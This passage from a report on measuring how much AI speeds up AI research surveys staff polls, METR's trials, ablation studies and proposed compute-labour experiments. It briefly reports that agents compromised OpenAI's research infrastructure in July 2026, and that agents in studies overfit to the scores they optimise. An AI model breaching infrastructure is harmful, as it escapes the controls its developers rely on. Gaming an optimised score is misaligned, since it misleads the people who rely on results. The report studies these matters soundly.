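| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 people from research teams | Output compared with having no AI | Median about 4 |
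| Later in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | About 12 |

Cotra says staff report the last figure informally. The rise from 1.5 to 12 is weak evidence of a trend because both the question and the respondents changed between figures. The small surveys are also sensitive to individual answers. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, dropping the one person who reported an eightfold gain would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.15.

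In the 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and got 50% more done. These figures are at least consistent with each other. If 60% means working time, Claude would have made that part of the work about 1.8 times as fast, which is believable.

The March 2026 poll is harder to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt complained in the Redwood Research post on Mythos that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the question or how long people spent answering it. In June, Anthropic explained that the question was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. This excludes projects that people started only because AI reduced the effort involved, but not the extra tasks they add to an ordinary project. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat lower than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

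Greenblatt thinks that Anthropic employees who have thought about uplift in some detail would estimate it at closer to 1.5. If so, using a stricter definition of uplift changes the estimate more than moving from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview did.

### METR's review of the 16-person survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already maxed out most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument depended mainly on the views of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

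The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even if every respondent had chosen "unlikely", their estimates could have been anywhere from 0% to just under 50%.

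Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

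METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed these people hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with respondents on one side can still bias a survey, because some of the other 11 may also have misread the question and nobody asked them to reconsider.

The wording may have influenced respondents too. The survey's title named the safety level, and its opening lines described the survey as one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the framing and sample size minor problems, and the coarse answer options a significant one. It also doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they hadn't used for long.

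METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research during months of public use. The survey can support the weaker claim that, after some discussion, 15 of 16 employees thought the model had less than an even chance of replacing a junior colleague soon. Takeoff models need more than that because, as METR points out, AI could carry out all the experiments and speed up progress enormously while people still choose the direction.

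### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) ran a more detailed survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked in three ways about value, meaning how much more useful AI made their work to them, their team or its leaders.

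The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value. METR had expected speed to be higher, because people take on unimportant tasks that AI does quickly. In one of its examples, someone spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's tasks would have taken 3.9 times as long without it, but the website may be worth very little.

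METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to two value questions that should have agreed, which suggests that many respondents don't have a stable number in mind. One question asked how long it would take to deliver last month's value without AI, and the other asked what fraction of that value people could have delivered without it. Someone who would need two months, for example, should have been able to deliver half the value in one.

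METR also examined seven people who gave answers of 10 or more to at least two value questions. It could see public work from two and was confident that both were overstating. It doubted two others. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought this was better described as extra output than extra value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Their work may be different, but METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates because of it.

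The sample is far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. The median is therefore a poor estimate of uplift at a leading AI company, but the gap between speed and value probably exists there too.

The survey used the same wording to ask about other years, and the median estimates of uplift were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. By these estimates, uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months over the past year, but the forecast for the next year implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Kokotajlo assumes a doubling time of five months for coding uplift, which is a narrower quantity. Respondents may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may just be adding roughly the same amount each year. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show how accurate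 their forecasts were.

### Five answers from one workplace

Part of the disagreement about uplift comes from the survey questions. In the Cobb-Douglas model that Kwa (2026) applied to Anthropic, a researcher might spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, both before and after AI makes coding eight times as fast.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster does AI make the tasks of a typical week before AI? | 40 / (20/8 + 20) | 1.8 times |
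| How much faster would everyone have to work without AI to be as productive? | √8 | 2.8 times |
| How much longer would this week's tasks take without AI? | (160 + 20) / 40 | 4.5 times |
| How many people without AI would produce the same value? | 2.83^(1/0.585) | 5.9 |
| What share of the work does AI do? | 160 / 180 | 89% |

All five answers are correct. The fourth includes a penalty for parallel work, so doubling the staff raises output by only 50%. The fifth assumes that AI writes all the code, which would have taken a person 160 of the 180 hours. Taking the 89% to mean that people are now nine times as productive would overstate their productivity by a factor of more than three.

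The second question uses Greenblatt's definition of serial labour acceleration, which is the same as researcher uplift. It is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, at everything including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as productive without AI as it is today. Greenblatt estimates an uplift of 1.55 for Anthropic overall and about 1.75 for research engineering alone.

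A reader of the Redwood Research post objected that even this isn't ideal, because the faster staff would produce a different mix of work. In the example, they would do 2.8 times as much of everything, including code, while the real researcher writes eight times as much code and does no more of anything else. To answer, people have to decide how much extra thinking would make up for the missing code. The reader also considered the share of work done by AI and the time needed to repeat current tasks to be relatively useless measures, because both ignore how AI changes what a company works on.

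The questions about time can still give a good estimate if a survey asks both of them. Asking about tasks from before AI gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the benefit of writing more code. Asking about this week's tasks gives too high a figure, because the extra code is worth less than the original code. In the example, the geometric mean of the two answers, 1.8 and 4.5, equals the true uplift of 2.8. Economists use the same method when people change what they buy as prices change. The geometric mean is less accurate when coding and other work aren't equally important, or when one replaces the other more or less easily than in the example. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 it is about 3% too high, and with an elasticity of 2 it is about 20% too low. Even so, both questions are about real tasks, which people can probably judge better than an imaginary company.

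Questions to individuals can't fully measure the effect on a company, though. If one person writes code four times as fast and a colleague reviews it at the old speed, the project may hardly move faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

### With a tenth of the compute or half the staff

Researchers can also say how much their progress depends on compute and on colleagues, which historical data have struggled to separate. Here is what they should answer under the CES formula, if compute and labour have equal weights and there is no penalty for parallel work. The figures are the speed of progress relative to today:

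| σ | A tenth of the compute | Half the staff | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 4.3 |

Researchers can easily imagine having half the staff, but asking about it is nearly useless for estimating σ, because the answers range only from 0.67 to 0.73. Asking about a tenth of the compute distinguishes between values of σ much better. However, a low answer could mean either that compute has a large weight or that labour can't replace it.

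It would also help to ask researchers how much ten times the compute would speed up progress. Comparing this with their answer for a tenfold cut shows whether they think σ is above or below 1. If σ is 1, the cut slows progress by the same factor as the increase speeds it up. If σ is below 1, the cut has the larger effect, and if σ is above 1, the increase does. This holds for any weights and any penalty for parallel work.

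Existing answers come from very few people. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked about the scenario in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where 30 fast-thinking AI copies replace each employee. The five expected compute for experiments to become a bottleneck, but thought the extra labour could probably get considerably more out of each experiment.

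Davidson and Houlden's speed-ups of 10 and 28 come from these answers. With compute fixed, a tenfold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies an exponent on labour of 0.34, and a 28-fold speed-up implies 0.49, both below Greenblatt's 0.55. But much of the 900-fold increase is parallel labour, which is worth less than speed. If only the 30-fold gain in speed counted, the exponents would be 0.68 and 0.98. The interviews are therefore consistent with almost any view about compute bottlenecks. With five respondents, one person can also move the median a lot.

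The published answers from the AI Futures Project's 12 respondents are about research taste, so they don't help to estimate σ.

Interviews have done better at predicting which work AI would take over first. The participants in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and correctly expected the next few years to bring better coding assistants and then autonomous agents. Most predicted that solving the existing engineering tests would significantly accelerate AI research, but participants disagreed substantially about when AI would do all of a researcher's tasks. Researchers may therefore be a decent guide to the order of automation even if their dates are unreliable.

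Future interviewers should describe the cut in resources more precisely. Losing 90% of their chips tomorrow would ruin a researcher's project, but after a year to adapt, the researcher may have found ways to learn from smaller tests. Answers also depend on whether the final training runs shrink and whether other companies keep publishing ideas. A better question would specify that experiment compute falls to a tenth of its current level for a year, with staff, final training runs and outside research unchanged. It would then ask how long it would take, by the end of that year, to make what is now six months of progress.

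Interviewers could also ask teams whether they would prefer one more colleague or the chips that the same money would buy. Estimates of r from company budgets assume that managers already divide spending optimally between staff and compute. If nearly every team chose chips, that assumption would look doubtful, and compute's true weight would be larger than its share of spending.

### A survey worth repeating

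A good survey would follow the same people every quarter, for example 150 research staff at each of several companies. If about two-thirds of respondents gave answers within a factor of 1.8 of the typical answer, the average of 16 responses would have a standard error of about 15%, and the average of 150 would have a standard error of about 5%.

The fixed panel matters even more for measuring change. If people who give high answers in one quarter mostly do so in the next (a correlation of 0.8), the error in the quarterly change is about 3%, compared with 7% if each survey uses a new sample. A larger sample can't remove an exaggeration that everyone shares, but if people always exaggerate by the same factor, the growth rate is still right. Takeoff models could then take the trend from the survey and the level from experiments.

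When people leave, the organisers should replace them with others in similar jobs, and report results separately for those who stayed. Otherwise, hiring many enthusiastic users of agents would look like a jump in uplift.

Each person would estimate times for about ten specific tasks, half from their own recent logs and half from project records that predate coding agents. This would give both time figures from the worked example without asking anyone to imagine a different company. A few questions about compute and colleagues would follow, and respondents could answer with any percentage. The wording should stay the same from quarter to quarter and shouldn't reveal which result the company hopes for. METR's respondents complained of fatigue, so the survey should take perhaps 20 minutes.

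Interviewers can use time logs to identify some impossible answers. If the tasks a researcher now does with AI used to take 60% of their week, AI can't have made their old work as a whole more than 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast, even if it now does those tasks instantly. A researcher who reports a fourfold speedup must be counting new tasks or guessing.

Transcripts provide another check on researchers' answers. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. METR treats this ratio as a soft upper limit on true uplift, since it covers only work done with the agent and includes tasks that people wouldn't otherwise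 have done. A company could calculate the same ratio for each panel member and check any answer above it.

It's less obvious whose judgement to trust about the company as a whole. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they can see more than their own work. Greenblatt prefers employees who understand the exact definitions and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't typical. Both groups are worth asking, but separately from the panel, because managers may know little about how a task gets done and people who forecast AI for fun may already have an estimate they believe in.

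An outside organisation should write and run the survey, so that all the companies use the same questions and employees don't have to give their employer an awkward answer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a partial precedent, in which METR used employee surveys and about 15 interviews to assess Anthropic. The organisers should also ask respondents to predict the answers they will give in a year, and later publish how accurate those predictions were.

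## Controlled and natural experiments on AI research

If a company's experiment compute quadruples in a year while its staff doubles and its agents improve, you can't tell from its records which of the three made research faster. An experiment changes one of them and holds the others fixed. If the company gives extra chips to randomly chosen teams, those teams are on average no more talented than the rest, so any difference in results comes from either the chips or luck, and luck matters less as the number of teams grows. Such a trial would be worth running because Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ from company records was either 2.58 or −0.10, depending on how they measured compute.

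### METR's trial with open-source developers

The best-known randomised trials test access to AI tools rather than access to chips. Between February and June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

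*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers defined their tasks before the coin toss, which is an important strength of the design. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, commits or submitted changes, all of which AI can increase without anybody getting more done. METR also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, finding evidence for five.

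The slowdown is out of date, since nobody would use those models for serious work today. It also came from an unusual setting, in which developers knew their code very well, the projects had high standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. The gap between what developers believed and their measured times is probably the more lasting result.

### Developers who wouldn't give up AI

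METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%). An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast.

METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably underestimate the real effect. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

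Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5%, although the saving across all ten is 26%.

The tasks that developers did submit provide some evidence for this kind of bias. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld the tasks with the largest expected gains, including them would have raised the average.

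Other problems arose after the coin toss. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from withholding tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

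A company could avoid much of the trouble by randomising who gets a new model first. Everyone would still have an AI they were happy with a month earlier, so few would refuse to take part. The trial would measure the gain from one generation of models to the next, and forecasters need a series of such gains to extrapolate uplift.

### Which innovations produced the gains

Trials with developers measure what AI adds to labour. Experiments on AI models can show where software progress came from, and therefore how much of it might continue on a fixed stock of chips. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one innovation, train the model again and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same performance.

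Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several well-known improvements to language models. An earlier statistical study had estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, most of the improvements they tested made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but applying all the changes together gave only 7.9. Forecasters who multiply published gains will therefore tend to overstate progress.

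They then trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM, a standard design for language before 2017, and the other was the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. The Transformer's advantage grew as training compute increased. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, it contributes most of the total:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
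| Better division of compute between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The gains from the first two changes depend on the size of the training run and account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. In a very small run, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

The extrapolation is a serious weakness. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Epoch AI notes that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25%. But better tuning might have helped the LSTM, and nobody has repeated the comparison near the scale of frontier models.

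A company that tested designs only in small runs would have picked the right one here, because even small Transformers needed only about an eighth of the compute that an LSTM did. But it would have badly underestimated how much the choice mattered. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a method could do worse than its rivals in small runs and better in large ones. A company that relied on small runs would reject such a method.

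Their results also make software progress harder to measure. Suppose a developer trains the same modern design with more compute every year, without inventing anything. The design's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. For a takeoff on existing chips, the baseline should be the best current method at the largest scale those chips allow.

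### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments on training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. Patel and Han combined seven public model recipes with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using these combinations with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newest model recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

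The measured gain from using both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As with the ablations, this is much smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is about 44-fold. The yearly gain is also well below the usual estimate of threefold, perhaps because some improvements only help in larger models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a Transformer. Their comparison therefore leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest gain in the other study. Both find that later changes to model design made small models only modestly more efficient. Patel and Han add that much of this design work was instead meant to stop very large training runs from breaking down.

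If data explains most of the recent gains, compute may be less of a bottleneck. Ryan Greenblatt suggested to Patel and Han that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by training models on different data and comparing the results. But nearly all of these collections were selected from the same scrape of the web, and researchers can't keep improving the filtering forever. Data quality may also matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with bad.

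### Small experiments and large models

How much compute limits research depends heavily on whether results from small models hold in large ones. Recent experiments suggest that they often don't:

- Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. The best were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.
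- *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight methods for refining a trained model, in about 240 runs at four sizes. The ranking of the methods reversed as the models grew.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that in carefully tuned models of academic size, the differences between designs can almost vanish. To compare designs, its researchers trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens each.

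Epoch AI quotes a similar observation from Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and found that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at larger scale.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame much of this on poor tuning of training settings, such as the learning rate, which researchers choose by trial and error. In a model with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations of settings they tried came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations on small models will therefore often compare badly tuned methods. With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, Lourie and colleagues couldn't see any regular relationship between size and performance. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately.

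They tested their approach on where to place a component called a normalisation layer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They recovered the accepted answer from 1,535 small runs, which together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters each. One run of that size uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

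This result lends some support to the expectation of a fast takeoff. Planning and checking hundreds of small runs is tedious for people, but automated researchers could do it easily. Each unit of compute would then yield more information, which would mean a higher σ.

The method's predictions held for models about ten times larger than the small ones, but beyond that size, small random errors dominated. Under one reasonable assumption, even the answer about normalisation layers reversed at sizes beyond those tested. Lourie and colleagues also expect the method to fail for research on training data, because their comparisons work only if the data stays the same. This is a large exception, because better data seems to have produced most of the recent gains in small models.

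Some ideas do still work in large models. *AutoData* (2026) gives the example of Muon, an optimiser that came out of hobbyists' competitions to train a small model as fast as possible and now competes with the standard method in large-scale training. Ma's results include Muon among the fastest optimisers, so a real improvement can carry over to large models and still lose much of its advantage.

No study yet gives the fraction of a small-scale gain that remains at the frontier, which takeoff models need. Developers could calculate it from their own archives by recording the gain at each size for every change they tested at several sizes, including changes they later dropped.

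### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

When an outside event changes a company's resources for reasons unrelated to its research, analysts can treat it as a natural experiment. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

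On August 7, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the restriction cut Astra-class models' share of this compute from about a quarter to a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the episode as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work.

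The episode is good evidence that a developer can move chips to other research within a week. It provides almost no evidence about σ, because OpenAI published its compute allocations but not its research results. The chips may have gone to experiments that were nearly as valuable, or to whatever was ready. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safeguards, so ordinary Astra research had already shrunk before the second restriction.

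OpenAI could still learn more from its own records by comparing researchers who depended on Astra with colleagues who didn't, before and after August 7, and counting the improvements each group found. The second group wouldn't be a clean comparison, since it received the spare chips. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on compute, 17.2% more compute makes research about 7% faster, while a 59.2% cut makes it a third slower. A difference that large might be visible after a few months, but probably not after a week.

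### Developers with a tenth of the compute

Some developers have had far less compute than the leaders for years. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have nevertheless stayed a fairly steady distance behind American ones. This doesn't by itself show that compute hardly matters for research.

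A steady gap between a leading AI company and a follower is very weak evidence of how well the follower's own research is going, because a company that invents nothing and copies everything six months late improves as fast as the company it copies. Copying can also be quick. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

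Training on a leader's outputs (distillation) is harder to correct for because the follower benefits from the leader's training compute as well as its ideas. The size of the benefit also depends on the test. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model scored 83.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1. On PhD-level science questions, it scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it.

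Other differences between companies make compute look more important than it is. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. If companies with few chips invent less, it may be because the best-paid researchers work elsewhere.

Tracing inventions would be more informative than comparing finished models. For each widely used method, analysts would find out who discovered it and how much experiment compute they had at the time. Epoch AI's examples mostly come from companies with a lot of compute, since OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanism and its reinforcement learning method GRPO are counterexamples. A list of inventions would be incomplete, though, because leading companies keep many of their discoveries secret.

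### Randomising compute and labour

A trial could avoid these problems by assigning the resources at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. The simplest version has two levels of each, which makes four groups.

Suppose each team spends a month trying to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. The better-equipped teams have four times the compute, four times the staff, or both. Here are some made-up results, showing the average efficiency gain in the month:

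| | Normal staff | Four times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Normal compute | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Four times the compute | 5.4% | 8.0% |

Extra staff alone multiplies the gain by 1.2, extra compute alone by 1.35, and both together by 2. If σ were 1, the joint effect would equal the product of the separate effects. That product is only 1.62, so σ is below 1 and each input is worth more when the other is plentiful. A product above 2 would have meant σ is above 1.

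Analysts can calculate σ with the research equation, in which the pace of progress is proportional to F^λ, where F is research input. They set F to 1 for the normal team.

1. Quadrupling both inputs quadruples F. The pace doubled, so 4^λ = 2 and λ is 0.5.
2. With λ at 0.5, F is the square of the pace. Extra compute alone therefore raises F to 1.35², or 1.82, and extra staff alone raises it to 1.2², or 1.44.
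3. Write ρ for (σ−1)/σ. The CES formula then gives 1.82^ρ = γ·4^ρ + (1−γ) for extra compute and 1.44^ρ = γ + (1−γ)·4^ρ for extra staff.
4. Adding the two equations removes γ and leaves 1.82^ρ + 1.44^ρ = 1 + 4^ρ. The solution is a ρ of about −1, so σ is about 0.5.
5. Putting ρ back into either equation gives compute a weight γ of about 0.6.

The estimate of σ is sensitive to errors. If the teams with extra compute alone had gained 7.0% instead of 5.4%, it would have been about 1.4. Research results vary a lot from team to team, so a small trial could easily give an estimate on the wrong side of 1.

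Making the groups more different helps far more than adding teams. The table assumes that σ is really 0.5 and that about two-thirds of teams come within a factor of 1.5 of their group's typical result. It shows how far the joint effect would exceed the product of the separate effects, and how many teams each group needs for that gap to be twice its standard error:

| Difference in each resource | Joint effect divided by product of separate effects | Teams per group |
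|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.24 | 57 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 9 |
| 100-fold | 5 | 1 or 2 |

A real trial should have about twice as many teams, so that it is unlikely to miss the effect by chance. Even with nine teams per group, testing a tenfold difference in staff would take about 200 people, with single researchers in one group and teams of ten in the other.

Four groups are also the minimum, because they give only the three ratios needed to calculate λ, γ and σ. They can't be used to check whether σ is constant. A takeoff could raise labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same, so at least one more group should have that combination.

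Managers won't want to take chips away from their best teams. They could instead allocate part of each new cluster by lottery, so that some teams gain chips and none lose any. The company would have to stop teams from borrowing each other's chips and let the trial run for several months, since people need time to change how they work.

### AI agents as research subjects

A company can run a hundred times as many AI agents for one month, which it couldn't do with human researchers. It can also give some agents a small budget without hurting morale, and have them repeat a project with no memory of earlier attempts. *FML-bench* (2026) shows that such experiments are practical. It ran six agent designs on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, for 324 runs. Every agent used the same underlying model, so the differences in results came from the research strategy.

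A small trial would have a modest cost. *ResearchGym* (2026) limited each run to $10 of model use and 12 hours. A trial could have four groups of 50 runs, one for each combination of $10 or $100 of model use and 10 or 100 GPU-hours per run. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $44,000, three-quarters of it for GPUs.

Existing agent studies weren't designed to estimate σ, and most can't be used to do so. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran up to eight agents in parallel on data-science competitions and completed about eight times as many experiments. But each agent had its own GPU, so labour and compute always rose together. The results can therefore be used to estimate λ but not σ.

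*AutoScientists* (2026) comes closer because it changes the number of GPUs while keeping the agents' reasoning the same. Each experiment ran 1.52 times as fast with two GPUs and 2.18 times as fast with four. Roughly 30% of the original time was reasoning and other work that extra GPUs couldn't shorten. Even unlimited GPUs would therefore make a single experiment only a little over three times as fast, so a shortage of labour can also limit the gains from adding compute.

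Agents also waste GPU time, which would affect the result. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that eight leading models spent only 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer. In one run, the tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. An agent that stopped wasting GPU time could do nearly twice as much on the same chips, which would look to an analyst like a doubling of compute. An estimate of σ from one generation of agents may therefore be wrong for the next, so the trial would have to be cheap enough to repeat with every major model.

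*ComputeWise* cut costs by using a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs with their original timing and results. This made it possible to run hundreds of experiments without any real GPUs. The method works well for studying how agents manage a compute budget, but a simulation built on recorded runs can't show whether a new idea works.

The organisers should keep the final test hidden from the agents. In earlier work that Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite, choosing each agent's final entry by its true test score instead of the score the agent had been optimising raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Without a hidden test, agents with more labour would try more variants and find more that scored well by luck, so the trial would overstate the value of labour. The tasks should also be new to the agents.

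Small trials with agents can't establish what happens at the frontier, where a single experiment may use thousands of chips. A developer could partly address this by retesting each group's best ideas in models 10 and 100 times as large, then calculating σ from the gains that remain. Suppose that in the made-up results above, the teams with extra staff and normal compute lose a tenth of their gain at larger scale because they chose among many ideas using only small tests. If the other groups lose nothing, σ falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

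## Outside assessments and access to company data

An AI company can let outsiders read the records it already keeps, even though they can't randomise compute inside the company. METR read such records at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The result is the closest thing forecasters have to a direct measurement of the overall research speed-up, though only part of the evidence is public.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

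From August 12 to October 29, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list, which adds metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

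METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their benchmark scores. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also learned when most employees got access to each model. Those dates are useful because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it. Mowshowitz points out that it is much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged, when the data include internal models as well as public ones. Including the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

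Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such indexes assign each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and assume that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between the two. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

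METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. The table shows what the various estimates would mean for researchers. It uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration while experiment compute kept to its old trend:

| Estimate | Speed-up of overall progress | Researcher uplift required |
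|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 11 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 12 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark results can't show which is right.

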